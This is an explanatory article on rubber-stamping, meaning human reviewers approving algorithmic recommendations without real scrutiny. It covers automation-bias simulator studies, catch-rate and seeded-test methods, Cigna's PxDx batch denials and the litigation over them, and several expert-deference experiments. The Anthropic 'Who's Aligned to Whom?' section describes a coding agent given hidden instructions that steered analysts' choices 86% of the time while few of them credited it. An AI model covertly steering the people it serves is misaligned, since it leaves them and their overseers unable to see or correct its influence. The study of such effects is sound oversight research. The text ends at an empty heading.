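# Rubber-stamping of algorithmic recommendations by human reviewers

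## What rubber-stamping is and how to recognise it

In many organisations an algorithm recommends a decision and a person makes it. A bank's model recommends refusing a loan, or a coding assistant proposes a command, and a human reviewer approves or rejects it. Lawmakers rely heavily on this arrangement. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a person's presence does not make the oversight reliable, because people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on handing work to AI agents, cites a similar argument by Green (2022) that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps.

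Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without examining the case closely enough to notice if the recommendation were wrong. A reviewer who approves a recommendation unread has rubber-stamped it, even if it was correct. Missing a mistake after reading the file properly is an ordinary error.

### The terms, in one example

An imaginary city office pays grants for home insulation and receives 10,000 applications a year. A model reads each application and recommends paying or refusing. A caseworker, the reviewer, can accept or change the recommendation. The model also gives each case a score, which here is the estimated probability that its recommendation is right.

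The office has set a threshold score of 98%. For applications that meet it, the caseworker sees a short summary and an approval button; for the rest, the caseworker opens the full file. Seven thousand applications meet the threshold and form the low-scrutiny group, and the other 3,000 form the high-scrutiny group.

All this makes sense only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases with a score of 90% turn out as the model predicted. But calibration describes averages, which can hide a group of cases where the model does much worse. Suppose 1% of the 7,000 recommendations in the low-scrutiny group are wrong, which makes 70 errors. If 350 of the applications concern flats and the model gets 10% of those wrong, flats account for 35 errors, half of the total, but the average error rate is still 1%.

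The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. An office can calculate it from its logs. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers detect. Calculating it requires a separate source showing which recommendations were wrong.

A reviewer also needs information besides the algorithm's output. Meyer (2024) points out in *Doing AI* that a person without it can add nothing useful to the decision. He asks whether a credit decision counts as human when the bank employee has only the algorithm's output. A caseworker who has only the model's summary is in the same position, however long they look at it.

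### The flight-simulator experiments

One of several causes of rubber-stamping is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. Psychologists first measured automation bias in simulated cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions.

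*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with eighty students. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to flag six that called for a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

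Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. These are errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning. Errors of commission occur when a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), even though accurate gauges were on the same screen, and 23% followed all six.

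Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. Those with the aid followed its mistakes even though they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

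People in the simulator may have looked at the gauges and disbelieved them, or they may not have looked. Skitka tested this with written scenarios that showed the computer's recommendation and the gauge reading side by side and stated how reliable each was. The preference for the computer disappeared, and people generally chose the more reliable source, though they leaned somewhat towards action over inaction. The simulator errors therefore probably came from not looking. However, the scenarios had no joystick to operate and no time limit, and people may judge better when they have nothing else to do.

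In a further simulator experiment with 144 students, most of the obvious remedies failed. Adding a second crew member had no measurable effect on commission or omission errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction. Training that explained the two kinds of error cut commission errors to 2.59 out of six, against 3.84 with ordinary training, but had no measurable effect on omission errors. This matters for the grants office because a high score, much like an alarm that fails to sound, gives the caseworker no signal that anything needs attention. Training staff about bias may therefore help least in the low-scrutiny group. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn more generally that "over-reliance" covers several mechanisms, and that the favoured responses, training and new procedures, do not address all of them.

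### Why a high approval rate proves nothing alone

A reviewer's approval rate does not show whether they are catching errors. If 30 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 at random has the same rate but catches only about one of the wrong recommendations. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the same point about sign-offs in safety-critical engineering, where a record of human acceptance does not establish that the accepted work is correct.

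The office can distinguish these two people by the share of known errors each one catches. It can run a seeded test, planting files with known mistakes among the real ones and counting how many the caseworker finds. It can also use blind review, in which a second person examines the same files without knowing what the model or the first reviewer decided.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends tracking the catch rate on planted faults over time and comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Ghanem writes that an operator who never overrides a machine that is sometimes wrong "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This is right over a long enough run. At an error rate of 3%, a batch of 100 recommendations contains no errors about one time in twenty, so a hundred straight approvals are weak evidence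 of rubber-stamping, but a thousand are very strong evidence. An override rate that matches the error rate does not show that the operator is reviewing properly, since someone who rejects recommendations at random could match it too.

Errors planted to test a reviewer may not resemble the model's real mistakes, because whoever plants them decides what they look like. A caseworker may spot an obvious planted error but miss the model's own, especially after reading the model's reasons. To detect this, Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones. A ratio of one indicates that the reviewer's failures are independent of the model's, and a ratio above one means that the reviewer tends to fail where the model does.

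Time per case is useful mostly when it is very short, because a reviewer who approves a forty-page file in four seconds can't have read it. A longer time shows less, and a drop in time can have innocent causes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a new interface to check an AI agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Visible activity is no better a guide. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI tools, described staying busy in an exchange without necessarily thinking about its content, and no single behaviour consistently marked their oversight as effective or ineffective.

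Some participants in that study deliberately checked less where the stakes were low, so calling a reviewer careless requires a benchmark for how much checking is sensible. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* constructs one for flight simulation by defining how an operator with several tasks should divide attention and assigning a penalty to the strategy the operator actually follows. A single inequality is enough for case files.

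### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making when

e(s) × d × L > c

Here e(s) is the chance that the recommendation is wrong at score s, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose that in the grants office a wrong decision costs €1,000, and a check takes 24 minutes, costs €16 and finds 80% of errors. A check is then worth its cost when the chance of error, e(s), exceeds 16 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 2%. If the scores are calibrated, this means checking any case that scores below 98%, which is the threshold the office chose. Checking a file with a 1% chance of error saves €8 on average and costs €16. A caseworker who accepts the recommendation on that file without opening it is rubber-stamping by definition, but is also behaving sensibly.

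In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gives a more detailed version in which the worker chooses how many minutes to spend checking. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average. Repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it adds C minutes of work later. Checking saves time only when the error rate is above κ / (C − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and C = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. Above it, a well-informed worker checks until errors get through in only 0.85% of drafts, whatever the starting rate. A better model therefore makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the share of drafts with missed errors until its own error rate falls below the threshold, at which point the worker stops checking.

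Lack of time raises c, the cost of a check. Examining all 3,000 files takes 1,200 hours. If the office allows only 600, each file a caseworker examines leaves another unexamined, and the cost of a check becomes the saving lost on that other file. Suppose the unexamined file most worth checking has an 8% chance of error, so that checking it would save €64 on average. The cost of any check then rises from €16 to €64 and the break-even error rate from 2% to 8%, so the caseworker starts approving files without checks that would have been worthwhile a month earlier.

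Reviewers also weigh the consequences for themselves, which may differ from those for the organisation. Meyer describes a no-win position in systems that rarely fail, where a person who overrides a correct recommendation causes a failure that would not otherwise have happened, and will very likely suffer for it. That expected trouble adds to c. A larger reward for getting a task right should make reviewers more willing to check, and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment in which a larger bonus reduced overreliance.

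The caseworker does not know e(s) and acts on an estimate, which can be wrong if they do not understand the model's caveats. Suppose the documentation warns that the developers trained the model on houses and that its scores are unreliable for flats. A caseworker who has not taken this in sees 99% on an application for a flat and assumes a 1% chance of error. The true chance is 10%, so the caseworker skips a check that would save €80 on average, believing that it would save €8. Not knowing how the model fails on flats also lowers d, because the caseworker does not know which page to read twice.

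Lijo quantifies the effect of mistakes of this size. With κ at five minutes, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of working time per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. These figures assume an error rate high enough that even this worker still checks a little. A worker who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses only about seven minutes.

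An experiment in the same paper supports this for AI reviewers. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs containing figures from company filings. When the reviewer was told that the drafter made errors at a tenth of its true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. When it was told the true rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it tended to check all or nothing, switching near the break-even point. The instructions spelled out the costs, and no people took part, so the result illustrates the logic but is weak evidence about human reviewers.

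The all-or-nothing pattern follows from the inequality. Scores vary smoothly, but c includes the effort of opening and understanding the file, so a very small check is seldom possible. Two grant applications scored at 97.9% and 98.1% differ by only €1.60 in what a check would save, yet the reviewer spends 24 minutes on one and accepts the other with a click. The office then builds the threshold into its software, where it stays even when the error rates change.

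Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that a tiny difference in workers' ability to detect errors can flip their decision to hand a task to AI. In their model, a worker chooses whether to hand over the task and how hard to verify the output. The worker's expected benefit is linear in the probability of handing the task over, so the best choice is nearly always to hand it over with certainty or not at all. Workers in the basic model have no biases or false beliefs, but they weigh their own effort against their own losses, which may differ from the institution's. Their rational choices can therefore leave the institution worse off than before it had the AI.

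### The 10,000 applications

In an ordinary year, 1% of the recommendations in the low-scrutiny group are wrong, and all 70 errors go through. In the high-scrutiny group, 450 recommendations (15%) are wrong. The caseworkers catch 360 of these (80%) and miss 90. For simplicity, we assume that they never override a correct recommendation.

Now let the error rate among the 7,000 rise to 5%, perhaps because installers have learned to produce invoices that the model scores highly.

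| | Ordinary year | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations, low-scrutiny group | 70 | 350 |
| Wrong recommendations, high-scrutiny group | 450 | 450 |
| Overrides in the records | 360 | 360 |
| Override rate, all cases | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Catch rate, high-scrutiny group | 80% | 80% |
| Catch rate, all cases | 69% | 45% |
| Errors that go through | 160 | 440 |

Nearly three times as many errors now go through, but the review records and the time spent per case have not changed. A seeded test would still return 80% if the office planted errors only in files with low scores. Comparing the override rate with the measured error rate would help only if someone had measured the error rate again since the change. Complaints from some wrongly refused applicants may hint at the problem, but applicants who are wrongly paid will not complain.

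By the office's own calculation, the caseworkers should now open all 7,000 files, because a check that costs €16 would save €40. But they cannot learn this from the files they do open. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that outcome data exist only for the cases someone chose to examine. If the office retrains the model on the caseworkers' corrections, the new training data will also lack corrections from the low-scrutiny group, and the model may keep giving the bad invoices high scores. A random audit, which fully examines randomly chosen cases regardless of score, would cover those files too, and checking even a few hundred of them would probably reveal errors at several times the old rate.

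## Insurance claims denied in batches at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, covers or administers health plans for about 18 million people. Many states require a doctor on an insurer's staff to review a claim before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, which described software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", that lined up denials for Cigna's doctors to sign in bulk.

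### How a claim became a denial

An insurer typically denies a claim on medical grounds after a nurse has screened it and a staff doctor, called a medical director, has reviewed it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in question. Cigna therefore used to pay many small claims without looking at them. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings in 2010, led the team that built a cheaper way to deny them:

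1. The team listed certain tests and procedures and, for each, the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay.
2. After treating a patient, a doctor bills Cigna, giving one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
3. The software compares the two codes with the list. If they match, it pays the claim automatically.
4. If they do not match, it marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, who signs a whole batch electronically. The patient receives a letter with the director's signature.

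"We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, putting the pace at 50 claims in ten seconds.

PxDx sorts claims by whether two codes match, without producing a score. No doctor sees the claims that match. The mismatched claims supposedly need a doctor's judgement, but according to ProPublica they got almost no scrutiny either.

In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test, which cost a few hundred dollars, without opening the file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would let the company deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it. Examining a file properly cost as much as before, but Cigna now denied unexamined claims whose codes did not match instead of paying them. Mistakes in unexamined claims now cost the patient, or the clinic that could not collect its bill, instead of Cigna.

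### What an average of 1.2 seconds shows

The reporters drew on internal Cigna documents and interviews with former employees. One spreadsheet listed medical directors by name, and a column headed "PxDx" gave the number of cases each had handled. Former Cigna doctors said these numbers were denials. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director denied 121,000. The directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

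Denying 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for two months. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more medical directors. The doctors therefore lacked time because of how Cigna chose to staff the reviews, and the savings depended on that choice.

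Because the average was 1.2 seconds per claim, doctors can have spent a full minute on at most 2% of the claims. The time spent on any particular claim could still be far from the average. If a doctor signs 99 claims at 0.2 seconds each and spends 100 seconds on the hundredth, the average is about 1.2 seconds.

A quick denial can also be correct. If fifty claims in a batch all pair a vitamin D test with the same unlisted diagnosis, a doctor who knows the policy may need to read only one of them, provided the codes contain everything relevant. But two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims in the queue lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. That put the doctors in much the same position as Meyer's bank employee, who has only the algorithm's output.

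Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test in 2021 that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no documented deficiency, though one could hardly be documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. His file held information that the codes did not, and even a doctor who looked at the records made the wrong decision. This single case doesn't show how often Cigna wrongly denied claims.

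Appeals are one of the few ways to discover such errors, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong. If the people affected appealed at that 5% rate, 28,500 of the 30,000 errors would never reach an appeal. Appeals may be even rarer across the industry. PBS News Hour reported, from federal data, that customers appealed about 0.2% of the 49 million denials insurers issued in 2021. This is the selective-labels problem again, except that here patients choose which cases someone examines.

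### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". The company said it had created PxDx to speed up payments for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as "software (not artificial intelligence or an algorithm)" that matches billing codes against the company's published coverage policies. It said it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screenings, and only after treatment, so no patient went without care because of it. Most patients paid nothing extra after a denial, because clinics in Cigna's network should not bill them for it.

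In a longer statement, Cigna says that it automatically pays 94% of PxDx claims and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal. Cigna also says that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. It compares PxDx to the code checks of Medicare, the public insurance programme, and considers its own process more generous because a director reviews each mismatch. ProPublica disputes the comparison, reporting that Medicare's system blocks wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds.

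The low percentage is consistent with ProPublica's count. If 300,000 denials are less than 1% of the total, Cigna handled more than 30 million claims in two months, or about two for each person it covers, which is plausible. PxDx compares codes with a list, which makes it an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, although it involves no machine learning. A doctor can sign its output unread as easily as a neural network's. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

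In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed by both sides in that lawsuit, Cigna's lawyers wrote that directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. They disputed the 1.2-second figure and argued that directors could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. Muney, however, had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx denials. Cigna (2024) still defended itself by citing his explanation that PxDx let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

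### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. A similar case, *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al*, began in Connecticut that November (Law360, 2023). Both are proposed class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs ask to represent everyone affected.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss the California case in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A judge generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true at this stage, so the ruling determines what they may try to prove and is not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

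The plaintiffs said their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", finding that it conflicts with the plan's plain language.

Drozd also allowed a claim under section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity under that section. It does not specify how much the reviewer must read. Drozd reasoned that if the allegations were true, PxDx was making the denials, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee it. Federal law on employer health plans overrides many state laws,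 but he found that it does not override this one because the section regulates insurance.

Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible in evaluating each case. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors would find this difficult if they were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software".

Drozd ruled partly for Cigna, dismissing all the plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves. According to Cigna's summary, they could not point to anything in their plans that required payment. The remaining claims therefore concern how Cigna reached its decisions, a process that can be improper even if every denial was correct. Drozd also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx at all. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a particular letter after every PxDx denial and had sent none to these three. They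 offered no evidence to the contrary, though patients cannot easily tell whether software or a doctor denied their claims.

A fourth plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026 through a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On 24 August, the parties reported in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers had questioned eight of its witnesses. They proposed that the plaintiffs apply to represent the wider class by 29 October 2026, with further briefs due into March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027, so whether the doctors read what they signed was still unresolved.

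### The cost of disagreeing

A Cigna director who doubted a denial would have had to leave the batch and open the file, which takes time. Some reviewers also fear overruling a correct recommendation, which Meyer noted can get them into trouble. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default, with a penalty for departing from it. In the effort model in the previous section, the burden is instead the work of checking the recommendation.

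In their model, a person chooses between a safe and a risky action. Take a doctor deciding whether to order a follow-up scan, where ordering it is safe and skipping it is risky. An unneeded scan causes a loss c₁, and a missed disease causes a larger loss c₂. A doctor who weighs only these losses orders the scan when the probability of disease is above

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal penalty for being wrong against the algorithm's advice. A doctor who skips a recommended scan and misses a disease suffers an extra loss Δ₂. After a recommendation to scan, the threshold therefore falls to

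c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂)

A doctor who orders a scan against the algorithm's advice and finds nothing suffers an extra loss Δ₁, which raises the threshold after a recommendation not to scan to

(c₁ + Δ₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁)

Suppose that c₁ is 1, c₂ is 9, Δ₁ is 1 and Δ₂ is 10.

| Algorithm's advice | Doctor's loss from an unneeded scan | Doctor's loss from a missed disease | Doctor orders a scan above |
|---|---|---|---|
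| None | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Scan | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Do not scan | 2 | 9 | 18% |

Suppose a patient has a 7% chance of disease. Without penalties, the expected loss is 0.63 for skipping the scan and 0.93 for ordering it, so the doctor should skip it. If the algorithm has recommended a scan, the penalty raises the doctor's own expected loss from skipping to 1.33, and the doctor orders it.

This doctor has no false beliefs. The 7% already takes the algorithm's advice into account, so training the doctor to judge the algorithm's accuracy better would not change the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess show that people who face such penalties follow recommendations too often, which wastes information that they have and the algorithm lacks. They suggest that the algorithm should make a kind of recommendation less often if overruling it carries an especially large penalty, and should withhold its advice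 when its prediction is uncertain. Withholding advice gives the doctor less information but lets them use their own judgement in borderline cases.

The model assumes that the penalty exists, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that malpractice law can create one. In a study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people eligible for jury duty to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). They randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case, according to Medicine@Brown (2025). One left AI out, and the other four varied whether an AI had detected the abnormality and whether participants learned about its error rates.

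*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, and 78.7% did so for a missed lung cancer. Both shares were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Some of these participants would have blamed the radiologist anyway, so the percentages overstate the effect of the AI. Fewer participants sided against the radiologist when they were given information about the AI's error rate, which suggests that blame depends partly on how reliable jurors think the AI is.

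Participants saw only cases in which the radiologist was wrong and the patient came to harm. A radiologist who correctly overrules a false alarm spares the patient a scan and is unlikely to be sued, so legal risk mainly encourages radiologists to accept the AI's warnings. Bernstein worries that they will order unnecessary follow-up scans to protect themselves. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that Stremitzer, who worked on an earlier juror experiment, advised physicians to accept an AI's recommendation when in doubt, but still to use their own judgement.

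How a hospital organises the work also affects blame. In a later study by Bernstein's group, mock jurors sided with the patient less often after an AI-assisted double read of the scan than after a single read, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). But a double read takes more time.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws could encourage rubber-stamping if they protected doctors who followed wrong recommendations but not doctors who overruled correct ones, because agreeing with the AI would then carry even less legal risk.

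## Experiments in which experts did not notice that the AI was wrong or arbitrary

In several recent experiments, people had time to study each case and risked nothing by disagreeing with the AI, unlike Cigna's doctors, who spent seconds on each claim, or radiologists, who may fear a lawsuit if they overrule one. They still followed wrong or arbitrary recommendations, mostly without noticing, because they could not tell when the system was failing. The errors got through even though many participants examined the cases, so this is not always rubber-stamping in the strict sense.

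### A heart-sound classifier that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that nine were right in the first block of ten, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further clue that something had broken.

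Participants classified 81% of the sounds correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the AI's errors there, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

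Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and these unaided answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so lack of skill does not explain the decline. In the first block, the AI alone scored 90%, and participants would have done better by accepting all its answers. From the second block onwards, final answers given with the AI's help were less accurate than the unaided ones.

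A calculation shows why a failing AI is hard to recognise. Suppose a doctor working alone classifies 80% of recordings correctly, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's.

| AI's true accuracy | Disagreements in ten recordings | Chance the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 0% |

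A doctor who believes the advertised figure expects the AI to be right 86% of the time, so she should defer whenever she disagrees with it. By the third block the true figure is 20%, and deferring is usually a mistake. She can observe only that disagreements have become more common, and she may blame her own hearing for that.

Participants in the experiment also seem to have relied on an outdated estimate of the chance of error. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own answers fell faster than trust in the AI, although their answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI.

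Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. Participants heard isolated recordings, whereas a doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient. The AI's decline was also unusually steep, so a real fault may be harder to notice, especially for a doctor in a hurry.

### Doctors who saw the outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 223 doctors each treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered, whereas the heart-sound participants received no feedback on whether their answers were right.

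The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect on both groups. It worked moderately well in the first experiment and not at all in the second. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
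| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the labels look accurate. They gave an effective drug more often to the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the "low sensitivity" group. To notice the error, a doctor had to look only at patients who received the drug, 70% of whom recovered under either label. In a real clinic, the mistake would have left six or seven patients ill who would have recovered with the drug, because about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients did not receive it.

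In the second experiment, the average doctor left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover. That was enough to suggest that the drug did nothing, but the doctors still rated it moderately effective, even for the "low sensitivity" group. Vinas and colleagues attribute this partly to an illusion of causality, in which a treatment seems to work because people give it often and patients often recover. Doctors who gave more doses also tended to rate the drug more highly. The doctors' choices determined which comparisons were easy to make, so feedback did not correct the error.

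Vinas and colleagues recruited participants through an online survey platform and took their word that they were doctors. Participants had no information about each patient except the label, and they were not told whether anyone had tested the AI, so following the label was reasonable at first, but less so after dozens of recoveries. The researchers note that most doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, which is usually good practice.

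### Analysts who followed a coin flip

Many expert decisions have no single right answer, and an AI can influence them without making a mistake. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this at Anthropic. They asked 50 professional analysts to use the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it.

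Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the four analytical decisions they faced on the way:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare changes over time between enrolled farms and others (a method called difference-in-differences), or to compare their levels of productivity with statistical adjustments
- whether to estimate the effect for enrolled farms or for the whole membership
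- whether to weight all farms equally or by how much they produce

A competent analyst could defend either option in each pair. The choices still mattered because each could move the estimate by several percentage points, and the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst on each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

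This experiment measures deference rather than error, because analysts made a defensible choice whether they followed the agent or refused. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who followed a wrong recommendation gave a wrong answer. Here, a coin flip determined the agent's preference, so that preference did not depend on the merits of the options. If the analysts had chosen yield per hectare only because the case for it was good, they would have chosen it about as often when the agent argued for yield per unit of cost.

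The options led to different conclusions, although deferring may be sensible when two options seem equally good, since checking further takes time and avoids no error. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A separate coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent favoured. Its direct effect was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant.

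When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have had no intent to deceive by leaving the agent out, since people who ask why you chose a method usually want your reasons, not the name of whoever suggested it. But a manager could not have told from these explanations how much the agent had influenced the result.

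IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. However, only 11 analysts worked without it, and they chose to do so, according to 新智元. The percentages therefore correspond to about three flawed analyses out of 50 and six out of 11, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The gap is large enough to suggest that the agent helped, but how much it helped is uncertain.

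A reviewer checking the agent-assisted reports for errors would have found few, and could not have detected the agent's influence by looking for them. A seeded test could not detect it either, because it needs a known error to plant. Detecting this kind of influence requires blind review by a second analyst.

The second analyst would also need to avoid using the same agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that an agent with no assigned preferences picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams using it could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

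The trial probably overstates how strongly an ordinary agent would try to influence analysts, because this agent had hidden instructions to take a side. The trial used a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The difference between 86% and 50% still does not look like chance, but deference may be lower among analysts who know the subject well.

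### Biased hiring recommendations

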